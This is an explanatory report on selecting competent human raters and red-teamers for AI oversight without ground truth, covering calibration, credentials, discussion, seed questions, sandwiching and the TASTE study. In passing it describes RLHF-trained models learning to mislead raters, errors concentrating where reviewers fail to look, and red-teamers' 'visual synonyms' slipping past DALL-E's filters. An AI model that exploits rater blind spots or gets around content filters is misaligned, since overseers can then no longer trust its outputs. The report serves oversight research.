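# Identifying competent human overseers when correct answers are unavailable

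## The selection problem and what would count as competence

An *overseer* is a person whose judgment a developer uses to train, evaluate or approve an AI system. Overseers include *raters*, who score, compare or label AI outputs, and *red-teamers*, who look for a system's failures by trying to provoke them. On easy tasks, a developer can identify competent overseers by checking their judgments against the correct answers. But AI systems now do a good deal of work for which correct answers aren't readily available, and developers must choose overseers for that work using other evidence.

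Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page proposal for an experiment on whether a monitoring tool catches models that deceive their users. A developer asks five reviewers whether the experiment would settle the question. Three say yes and two say no, each saying they are about 90 per cent sure. One dissenter objects that the design has no control condition, but a supporter thinks a comparison in the appendix serves as one. The developer has no answer key and must decide whose judgment to use on the next two hundred proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers rate similar AI-written proposals.

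If the question has a right answer, the split means that at least two of the five are wrong. But we can't tell which side is wrong from the split, or from their confidence, since all five were equally sure. The question may well have a *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer to an item whether or not anyone knows it at the time of rating, but none of the people involved knows what it is.

### What raters and red-teamers do

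Raters' judgments influence a model mainly during post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main forms of human supervision for outputs that no program can verify, preference judgments and rubric judgments, and compares them on legal work. For a preference judgment, a rater reads two outputs and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer turns many such choices into a reward, a number that estimates how much people would like an output, and trains the model to raise it. For a rubric judgment, the rater scores a single output against criteria written beforehand, and those scores supply the reward. Rubrics document the basis for each score but miss whatever their writer did not foresee. Preferences can capture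 qualities that experts recognise but struggle to spell out, though they are harder to audit.

Developers also use AI systems as raters, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that they still use human input to train these raters and human judgments to evaluate them. If the five reviewers' verdicts became the standard for an automated reviewer, their mistakes could spread to every proposal it scored.

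In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe two jobs that red-teamers do: they write prompts to test the model, and they assess the outputs for risk. They usually record the prompt, the output, the category of the problem, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. The developer then decides whether the example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. In tests of the image generator DALL-E, red-teamers found that certain "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

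Developers can also reuse red-teamers' prompts after the campaign ends. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI used these prompts as seeds, had a language model generate more like them, and built automated safety tests from the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, still reports tests on requests drawn partly from adversarial human red-teaming. If the red-teamers never thought to look for a kind of failure, the later tests can therefore miss it too.

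### Why persuasive wrong answers raise the stakes

Training on approval rewards a model equally for being right and for looking right to a particular group of raters when those raters cannot tell the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk that a model may get better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, without any developer having intended this. The model does not need anything like an intention to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) notes that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

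Suppose one reviewer always spots faulty arithmetic but never notices a missing control condition. After enough training on that reviewer's verdicts, faulty arithmetic becomes rare in the model's proposals because it lowers the reward. Missing controls stay as common as before, or become more common if leaving them out makes a proposal shorter and cleaner. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call this optimisation pressure, which concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A rater's systematic errors do more damage than random slips because they push the model the same way every time, while random slips partly cancel out over thousands of ratings.

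Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones. In their example, an AI system doing research gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. For red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues similarly expect that as models reason better in specialised fields, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is.

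*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the aim as letting a limited overseer with far fewer resources evaluate and steer a more capable system. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Each system points out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge only has to recognise them rather than find them.

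This makes the choice of judge more important, if anything. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier that helps judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they would unaided, but magnifies the existing biases of judges below it. They offer the threshold as an intuition and list ways it could fail. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that the framing of evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, even if every statement in the debate is true.

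Bowkis and colleagues write that carefully selecting and training judges is one way to improve the training signal, but they expect it to be insufficient because they consider human judgment fundamentally limited. They look instead to protocols that break a hard task into easier ones. Some of these smaller tasks, they acknowledge, will still require judgment on points where experts disagree, so someone will still have to choose the judges.

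### Three ways for an answer to be missing

What a developer can test depends on why the answer is missing. Some answers can be found but are too expensive to get for every case. Irving and Askell give the example of whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law to decide. In the research proposal, the equivalent might be whether the analysis code in the appendix does what the text claims. A specialist could settle that in three days, so the developer can pay for answers on a handful of proposals, but not on two hundred, and can test overseers' accuracy on that handful. For research on oversight methods, Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that an expert can check easily and a non-expert cannot, and the same tasks would serve to test people. The weakness of this test is that proposals a specialist can settle in three days may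 differ from those no specialist can settle at all.

Other questions can be answered only later. Nobody knows whether the proposed experiment will detect any deception, but somebody could run it and find out. For such questions, the developer can test forecasting skill by asking each candidate for a probability and comparing it with the eventual result. Using finished research can shorten the wait, provided the candidates have not seen the results. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest testing AI agents on completed projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends.

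Outcomes are an imperfect guide to quality. Yang and colleagues observe that a strong legal brief can lose because the law or the facts were against it, and a weak one can win. A well-designed experiment may also turn up nothing, and a developer sees outcomes only for proposals that somebody funded. The problem is more serious in safety work, where a developer may learn which reviewer was right only after deploying a dangerous system, when it is too late.

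Reasonable people may keep disagreeing on some questions because they weigh things differently. Whether to fund research on deception or research on privacy is partly such a question. Irving and Askell expect disagreements between individuals and cultures to persist even when everyone has all the time and information they could want. Jain and colleagues claim that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

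That does not make every rater competent at every value-laden task. A developer can still test whether raters understood the text, have the facts right, apply a written policy as it stands, and give the same preference when the wording changes. If the job is to report a community's norms, the developer can also test knowledge of those norms, although the form of the question matters. Irving and Askell use a game in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. To learn what a group considers correct behaviour, they say, one should ask its members how much the recipient *should* return, not how much most recipients *do* return. None of these tests shows that a rater's weighting of deception against privacy is correct, so a developer who drops raters because their weighting is unusual is making a value judgement, even if it looks like quality control.

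The proposal contains questions of all these kinds, and a single score doesn't show which of them the reviewers disagreed about. It seems sensible to split the question up before testing anybody.

### Reliable and wrong

*Validity* is how closely a rater's judgments track the quality the developer wants to measure. *Reliability* is how consistent judgments are across occasions or raters, whether or not they are right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct.

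Suppose a developer has twenty proposals and knows from later work that ten are sound and ten have a fatal flaw. Three raters, who do not know this, judge all twenty in March and again in June.

| Rater | Same verdict in March and June | Correct verdicts each time | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 90% |
| Ben | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Carla | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 55% |

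Anna approves any proposal with a long statistical appendix. This rule is easy to repeat, so her reliability over time is perfect, but she is right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. She is also badly calibrated, because she claims 90 per cent confidence. Ben changes his mind on six proposals, so a developer who looked only at repeatability would rank him last, yet he is much the best judge of the three. Carla is as inaccurate as Anna, but her confidence matches her record. This helps others decide how much weight to give her judgments, but it doesn't help them find the flawed proposals.

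Repeatability does limit accuracy. When a rater reverses a yes-or-no verdict on a factual question, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If *d* is the share of verdicts that change, the rater's average accuracy over the two occasions can be at most 1 − *d*/2. Ben changed 30 per cent of his verdicts, so his accuracy could be at most 85 per cent, and it was 80 per cent. Anna changed none, so her limit was 100 per cent. The same limit applies to the average accuracy of two raters who disagree on a share *d* of the items. Heavy inconsistency or disagreement therefore rules out high average accuracy, but a perfectly consistent rater can still be wrong on every item by repeating the same wrong answers.

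### What a test without an answer key can detect

The developer in the opening case cannot fill in the table's column for correct verdicts. The developer must instead look for signs that competence normally produces, and each available sign has other possible causes. Competent raters give consistent verdicts, but so does Anna. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which compares a rater's discrimination between different items with inconsistency on repeated ones, has the same weakness. Competent raters also tend to agree with one another, but Yang and colleagues warn that high agreement can arise when raters converge on surface cues only loosely connected to quality. Someone who predicts other raters' answers well may understand the subject, or may just know what the others usually get wrong.

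The usefulness of a consistency test for selecting overseers depends heavily on how often incompetent candidates pass it. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 30 are competent, and 27 of those 30 pass. If 42 of the 70 incompetent candidates also pass, 39 per cent of those who pass are competent, which is not much better than the 30 per cent expected from picking at random. If only 7 of the 70 pass, the figure is 79 per cent. Measuring how often incompetent candidates pass requires knowing who they are, which takes ground truth.

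Irving and Askell asked in 2019 whether researchers could distinguish good judges from bad ones. They suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. Ideally, they wrote, a filter for selecting judges would need no independent source of truth, but an experimenter would still need one to test it. They did not assume that good filters exist, and they worried that a filter might introduce its own bias into the choice of judges.

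One way to select overseers is to test a filter on questions with known answers, then use it on questions without them. This works only if skill at judging carries over from one kind of question to the other. Irving and Askell list whether it does as a separate open problem. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can directly measure how well an AI agent's performance transfers to a task that nobody can mark.

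AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda has a section on systematic human error, which it attributes to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and that the quality of its outputs can be known in principle, even if not immediately. This assumption covers answers that are costly to obtain or arrive late, but fits less well where people differ over values. One proposal is to study giving less weight to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated, which presupposes a measure of how often those raters are right. The agenda also notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and proposes studying whether AI models give similar signals. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds cognitive science as well as computer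 science, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025.

The agenda also covers people who audit the actions of AI systems that might be working against their developers. Such an auditor may see a long stream of material that is nearly all harmless, and AISI notes that it is hard to stay attentive when failures are rare. A batch of twenty proposals, half of them flawed, would reveal very little about an auditor's ability to do so.

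## What credentials, experience and stated confidence show

The developer with five reviewers and no answer key could start with the easiest checks, which are to read the reviewers' CVs, ask colleagues whose judgment they respect, and ask the reviewers how sure they are. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these signals on questions with known answers, mostly in fields far from AI. Credentials often help tell professionals from the public, but none of the three signals is much good for picking the best professional in a group.

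### Status within a profession

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested 123 experts in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as quarantine, frog ecology and public health. Each workshop mixed relative newcomers with people who had decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately scored how well each person in the room, including themselves, would do on test questions, from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases.

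People agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's scores for themselves and their peers' average scores for them ran from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even though some groups had little information about each other beyond a one-minute introduction. Peer scores also rose with years of experience in every workshop. But the correlation between peer score and error on the first round of questions ran from −0.39 to 0.22, where a negative correlation means that people with higher peer scores were more accurate. None of these six correlations was statistically significant.

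These groups were too small to show that status is useless. A correlation must be about 0.4 to be statistically significant in a group of 25, and about 0.55 in a group of 13. In four of the six correlations, high-status experts tended to be more accurate, and the unweighted average of the six is about −0.17. If that is the real strength of the link, status accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, which is little help in choosing one reviewer out of five. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to find the accurate ones.

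In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives, such as payments and comparisons with other workers. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and heavily cited academics less accurate than their less cited colleagues. Having written a paper on the type of incentive in question made no difference. PhD students did at least as well as the academics. When asked in advance, the academics had expected highly cited forecasters to do better and PhD students to do worse, so a developer who relied on the academics' advice would have hired the wrong people.

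*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on the next, and in DellaVigna and Pope's data, accuracy on a single trial forecast predicted accuracy on the rest. Some forecasters were therefore more skilled than others, but their CVs did not show which ones. Flight experience also failed to predict pilots' scores on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index.

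One likely reason is that candidates have already been selected for their credentials by the time anyone compares them. Burgman and colleagues note that in two of their workshops every participant had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so qualifications could hardly distinguish them. Height matters in basketball, but it won't help a coach much in choosing among five professional players. The same applies to the five reviewers if they all have doctorates and all work on AI safety. The evidence for credentials is better on the separate question of whether the developer needs people with doctorates at all.

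### Professionals against the public

In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) found that experts had a clear advantage in predicting survey results. The researchers surveyed about 3,100 people in Germany on whether public spending on schools should rise. One group received no information, another learned that spending was €7,300 per pupil per year, and a third group could click to see that figure. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 members of the public to forecast the share of each group that wanted more spending. The main comparison uses only the 1,024 members of the public who made their forecasts without extra help.

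| Group in the survey | Wanted more spending | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see it | 72% | 53% | 40% |

On average, the professors' predictions were off by 10 to 19 percentage points and the public's by 18 to 32. The professors also correctly predicted that telling people the figure would reduce support more than just offering it, while the public expected the opposite. Only about 8 per cent of the professors had published on the economics of education, and they did no better than the rest. Grewenig and colleagues therefore attribute the professors' advantage to general forecasting skill.

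Missing information explains only part of the public's error. The researchers told some people that 78 per cent had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before. This figure was close to the correct answer for the group with no information, but the average forecast rose only from 47 to 53 per cent. When people explained how they had reached their forecasts, 57 per cent of the public described intuition or gut feeling, while 48 per cent of the professors described some form of deduction.

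The size of the expert advantage can also depend on the task the developer sets. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the academics when predicting how hard people would work, but they ranked the 15 incentives just as well. This matters for raters because a preference judgment requires only the order of two outputs, whereas a rubric score requires a level. A non-expert who cannot say whether a proposal deserves a 2 or a 4 might still pick the better of two. Relying on this would be risky, though, because the public in Grewenig's study got the order wrong. Both studies also asked about the behaviour of ordinary people, which everyone has some experience of, whereas few members of the public have any experience of control conditions in experiments on deceptive models.

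Experts sometimes have no overall advantage. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of social scientists forecast 12 measures of American society, such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, month by month for a year. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, although they did significantly better on four measures. Unlike in the economists' studies, scientists did better on topics where they had expertise. Teams chose what to forecast, so those results may partly reflect good choices of topic. The findings on specialism are hard to reconcile, so a developer shouldn't assume it helps.

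### When experience produces skill

Experience seems to build skill in some jobs and only confidence in others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out what separates the two kinds of job. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuitions are often very good, such as fire commanders. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

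They concluded that an intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, so that signs available at the time of the judgment are reliably linked to what happens later. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect some infections before blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but have no reliable public signs to learn, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler similarly note that experience can give accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

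Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting tested experts in an environment that isn't regular. According to Kahneman and Klein, highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. They blame the task, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of course notes on Tetlock's work, knowledge of the subject raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. People who drew on many small ideas and changed their minds readily did better than people who applied one big idea to everything.

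Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and accountants had real expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed poorly. People who select personnel, as the developer is trying to do, also performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

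How much people learn from experience in rating AI outputs depends a great deal on the task. Programmers who review AI-written code can run it and see it fail within a minute, so over years of reviewing they probably do learn which code will run. They learn less about which code hides a security hole, because nobody may find the hole for a year, if ever. A rater who compares two chatbot answers about a medical symptom will usually submit a choice and move on without learning what was wrong with the patient. If the rater hears anything, it may be that a supervisor or most of the other raters chose differently. Raters can learn from such quick, clear feedback, but they learn to choose like the supervisor or the majority. Raters of research proposals have to wait months for a result, and they get one only if somebody funds the experiment.

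Training also changes which signs of quality raters can rely on. Suppose a rater learned on early models that muddled wording usually goes with muddled reasoning. Once developers have trained newer models on the choices of thousands of such raters, the wording is clear even when the reasoning is muddled. A rater with five years of experience who still judges reasoning by its wording could therefore do worse than a newcomer who never formed that habit.

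Feedback can even confirm a mistake. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them, which made his predictions seem correct. Something similar could happen to Anna, the rater who approves any proposal with a long statistical appendix. A model that learns from her verdicts will write longer appendices, so the proposals will look better to her every month, and she may well conclude that her judgments are improving the model.

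The developer should ask how often a candidate has made this kind of judgment and then found out whether it was right, rather than look for years of experience on a CV. A reviewer who has run fifty experiments and watched twenty of them fail has probably learned more about experimental design than one who has reviewed five hundred proposals without hearing how they turned out, who may have learned mainly what proposals look like. Because expertise is fractionated, the developer should ask about each part of the job separately. The same person may have had good feedback on sample sizes and none on whether a model would behave differently once it could detect that it was being monitored.

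A colleague's recommendation is worth more if the colleague can name judgments that turned out right. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their peers, and a firefighter who says that a fire would have spread less under another commander has watched both commanders at work. But in Burgman's workshops, peer scores were no better a guide to accuracy when most participants knew one another professionally.

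### How to measure confidence

Kahneman and Klein argue that a feeling of confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. Repetitive, flimsy evidence can therefore make people too sure of themselves. A reader of an AI-written proposal faces this risk, because one model wrote the problem, the method and the expected results, and they fit together even if the central assumption is wrong. Overconfidence can persist even after people learn that their judgments are poor. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. He still felt that he could tell how well each new candidate would do.

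To measure a rater's calibration, the developer collects judgments on questions with known answers, groups them by stated confidence and compares each group with the share that proved correct. Seed questions, which are items whose answer the organiser knows and the rater doesn't, can provide the data. If *n* is the number of judgments in a group, *N* the total number, *c* the confidence stated for the group and *a* the share correct, one common summary is

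calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *a*|

Suppose a rater, Dev, judges 100 proposals. He is 90 per cent sure about 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. He is 60 per cent sure about the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60 per cent. His calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

Dev is overconfident, but his confidence is still useful. He is right more often when he says 90 per cent than when he says 60, so the developer can treat his 90 as 75 and send the proposals he is less sure of to somebody else. A rater who says 70 per cent every time and is right 70 per cent of the time has no calibration error, but their confidence doesn't help the developer choose which judgments to check.

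A developer can learn little about calibration from a short test. A perfectly calibrated person who is 90 per cent sure of each of 20 answers still has a 13 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer right. An equally confident person whose real accuracy is only 75 per cent has a 23 per cent chance of getting 17 or more right.

### Comparing people by their confidence

Dev's confidence ratings of 90 for one proposal and 60 for another come from the same person using the same scale, but if Dev says 90 and a colleague, Ella, says 60, Ella may only be more modest. A developer who prefers the more confident rater is comparing people, and most of the evidence on such comparisons is poor.

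Grewenig and colleagues asked people to rate their certainty on a seven-point scale. More certain members of the public made better forecasts, but certainty made almost no difference among the professors. For the group with no information, the more certain professors forecast 65 per cent on average and the less certain 64. DellaVigna and Pope found that more confident PhD students, business students and online workers made smaller errors, but confidence was almost unrelated to how well people ranked the incentives. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger collection, more confident forecasters were less accurate. A comment that DellaVigna (2025) shared on social media attributes this to a subset of people who were persistently overconfident. If so, a developer who hired the most confident forecasters would hire from that subset.

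Among the social scientists, too, a track record of publishing on the topic contributed to accuracy, while subjective confidence did not, according to the Collaborative's lead researchers, quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review.

These results matter for anyone who weights votes by confidence. Suppose one reviewer is 90 per cent sure that a proposal is sound, and five others are each 60 per cent sure that it is flawed. If sound and flawed proposals are equally common, the reviewers' errors are independent and everyone is well calibrated, each vote should be weighted by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, where *p* is the reviewer's stated confidence. The confident reviewer's odds are 9 to 1. The other five have odds of 1.5 to 1 each, which multiply to about 7.6 to 1. The confident reviewer therefore narrowly outweighs them, and there is a 54 per cent chance that the proposal is sound.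 But if that reviewer is right only 55 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and weighting by stated confidence has overturned a majority that was probably right.

Goedde-Menke, Diecidue and colleagues report that people's sense of their own competence is usually a poor guide to their accuracy, and that weighting answers by it gives worse results than a simple average. A developer who still wants to use confidence could ask each reviewer to mark the third of their judgments they are surest of. Each judgment is then compared only with others by the same reviewer, so a boastful reviewer gets no more votes than a modest one.

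### What discussion does

Discussion improved participants' average accuracy in all six of Burgman's workshops. Everyone first answered privately. A facilitator then displayed all the estimates and led a discussion of each question, after which participants gave a second private answer. The group's average answer after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the first answer of its most respected member.

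Some of that gain may have come from seeing other people's numbers, since anyone with a wild guess could move it towards the rest. The questions also had documented answers, so one participant could bring a relevant fact that the others lacked. Discussion should also help with the research proposal, because a reviewer who spots the missing control condition can show it to the others. It is less clear that discussion would help with a dispute about how future models will behave, where nobody has the answer.

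Discussion can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose Anna talks to another rater who, like her, favours long appendices. Their agreement seems independent, so both go from 80 to 95 per cent sure, but it adds no evidence because they relied on the same sign. Even without talking, people who do a task side by side and see each other's answers can grow more confident while their average accuracy stays the same, because the weaker partner improves and the stronger one gets worse. A developer can check for this by recording raters' verdicts and confidence before and after discussion on questions with known answers. If confidence rises by 15 points and accuracy by only 2, discussion has made the raters more persuasive with little gain in accuracy.

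Group discussion may improve people's calibration without letting them influence each other's verdicts. Goedde-Menke and colleagues had groups discuss unrelated problems first. Afterwards, people's sense of their own competence matched their accuracy better, and weighting their answers by it worked at least as well as a prediction market, in which people bet on the answers.

### Confidence and discussion in TASTE

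*TASTE* comes closest to the developer's problem. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and assigned four researchers to each question. Working alone, each researcher scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and marked their confidence for that question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into pairs and spent an hour discussing their disagreements on the same five questions before revising their scores.

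Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

| Confidence | First ratings | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (n = 109; 47–65) | 46% (n = 91; 36–56) |
| Medium | 49% (n = 149; 41–57) | 42% (n = 136; 34–50) |
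| Strong | 59% (n = 70; 47–71) | 68% (n = 58; 56–80) |
| All | 53% (n = 328; 48–58) | 49% (n = 285; 43–55) |

The counts exclude ties. Including them, there were 370 comparisons of first ratings, 76 of them with strong confidence, and 65 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion. The ranges are rough 95 per cent intervals that treat every comparison as independent. The same people and proposals recur across comparisons, so the real uncertainty is larger.

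Baig and colleagues highlight a rise in agreement from 53 per cent for all first ratings to 68 per cent for strong-confidence ratings after discussion. Discussion alone did not produce this rise, since agreement across all ratings fell slightly, from 53 to 49 per cent. Only the strong-confidence ratings improved, from 59 to 68 per cent, and with so few comparisons that nine-point rise has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Discussion may have led people to drop the strong label from judgments they found they couldn't defend. Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's. This gave only 57 per cent agreement, on 44 comparisons, which they take as a sign that discussion adds something that averaging does not. That seems plausible, but the samples are too small to be sure.

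Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
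| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and missing background together account for about a third of the cases, and a developer can address them. Having only six minutes per proposal probably contributed to these problems. Later experiments could settle some of the differences in expectations, but screening for competence won't remove the differences in weights.

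Baig and colleagues then used confidence to choose the answers for their benchmark, a set of proposal pairs for testing AI models. They kept a pair if a researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they counted that researcher's preference as the correct answer, or "gold label". One researcher, R1, supplied 110 of the 166 pairs that qualified, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. They then limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs, 38 of them from R1.

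Counting pairs exaggerates differences in stated confidence. A researcher who marks strong confidence on *k* questions has scored 3*k* proposals, which can form 3*k*(3*k* − 1)/2 pairs before the two-point rule applies. Five questions give 105 pairs, and ten give 435. Someone who marks "strong" twice as often as a colleague therefore has about four times as much influence on the answer key.

R1's influence does not seem to reflect better judgement. On first ratings, R1 agreed with the other pair 59 per cent of the time, while R9 and R0, who supplied no gold labels, did so 60 and 58 per cent of the time. With strong confidence after discussion, R1 reached 62 per cent, and the six other researchers who gave such ratings together reached about 75 per cent. These figures come from a few dozen comparisons at most, and only 12 in R0's case, so they don't show that R1 was worse than anyone. Still,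 they show how a confidence filter can let the person most willing to claim confidence make most of the decisions, while excluding others who agree with their peers just as often.

All of these percentages measure agreement with peers. Baig and colleagues estimate the "accuracy" of human experts on the final benchmark at 77 per cent, but this is also the rate at which other researchers' scores matched the gold labels. The instructions asked raters to focus on questions where they could form preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with. A rater who followed them and marked "strong" may have meant "I am sure this is the better proposal" or "I am sure my colleagues will think so", and the filter would favour both. The team also collected ratings on another 24 questions from four of the researchers, using a slightly different method, but set them aside as lower in quality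 because agreement was much lower. That may have been right, but low agreement could also mean that those proposals were harder to judge. The study had no results from the proposed experiments, which could have helped to settle which it was.

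## Testing raters on questions with known answers

The most direct way to find out whether a reviewer can judge proposals is to give them proposals whose quality the developer already knows. The developer mixes these proposals, called seed questions, into the reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer judges correctly. Unlike a CV or the reviewer's stated confidence, this count measures accuracy. However, the developer wants to know how well the reviewer does on questions without known answers, which seed questions cannot test directly.

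### Where the answers come from

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest testing experts on measurements that somebody has made but not published, and that resemble the ones a study's organisers would like to make but can't. One seed question they describe, from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, asked 48 experts how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for salmonella. The organisers knew that the answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

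Other test questions have answers that become known only later. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about future events over questions about the past. Nobody can look up the answers to questions about the future, but the organisers have to wait for them, so many studies use past events anyway. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on historic changes in food prices before asking them to forecast future ones. The test questions closely matched the real ones because both concerned food prices, but none of the historic prices came from a country that had just left the European Union.

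A developer can also take sound work and break it, for example by deleting the control condition from a good proposal. Planted errors are cheap, because the developer only has to confirm that the change introduced a flaw. (Organisers can plant flaws in a model to test red-teamers, too.)

In *sandwiching*, the answers come from people who know more than the raters. Experimenters choose a task on which an AI model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well the non-experts did. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports the first trial. In the trial, people answered exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. Those who could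 chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried simple additions, such as showing people opposing arguments, and found no overall advantage over an ordinary chat with the model.

These experiments compare methods of oversight rather than people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between what a model achieves under non-expert and expert supervision. To test people instead, a developer would give every candidate the same model and method, then compare the candidates' verdicts with the experts', which works only if the experts are right.

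### How specialists did on planted errors

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health to check claims in reports by AI research agents, which are programs that search the literature and write long syntheses of it. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Agents wrote reports on those questions, and the student picked the three they felt most confident about checking and labelled about 40 claims in each. The students knew that the claims included hidden test items and that full pay depended on passing.

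About a quarter of the claims were test items. To make the false ones, Huang and colleagues altered real sentences from the reports, using kinds of mistakes that AI agents had made in a pilot study, such as misattributing a citation, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. For the true items, they chose narrow claims, such as a single statistic, and had an AI model compare each claim with its cited source before a person checked it again.

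The specialists labelled 60.8 per cent of the 143 items correctly, despite reporting high confidence. This poor result should be interpreted with care because 120 of the items were false. Somebody who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. Leaving out the planted errors, only 27 per cent of the claims were unsupported, so specialists who sensibly expected most claims to be true were at a disadvantage on the test items.

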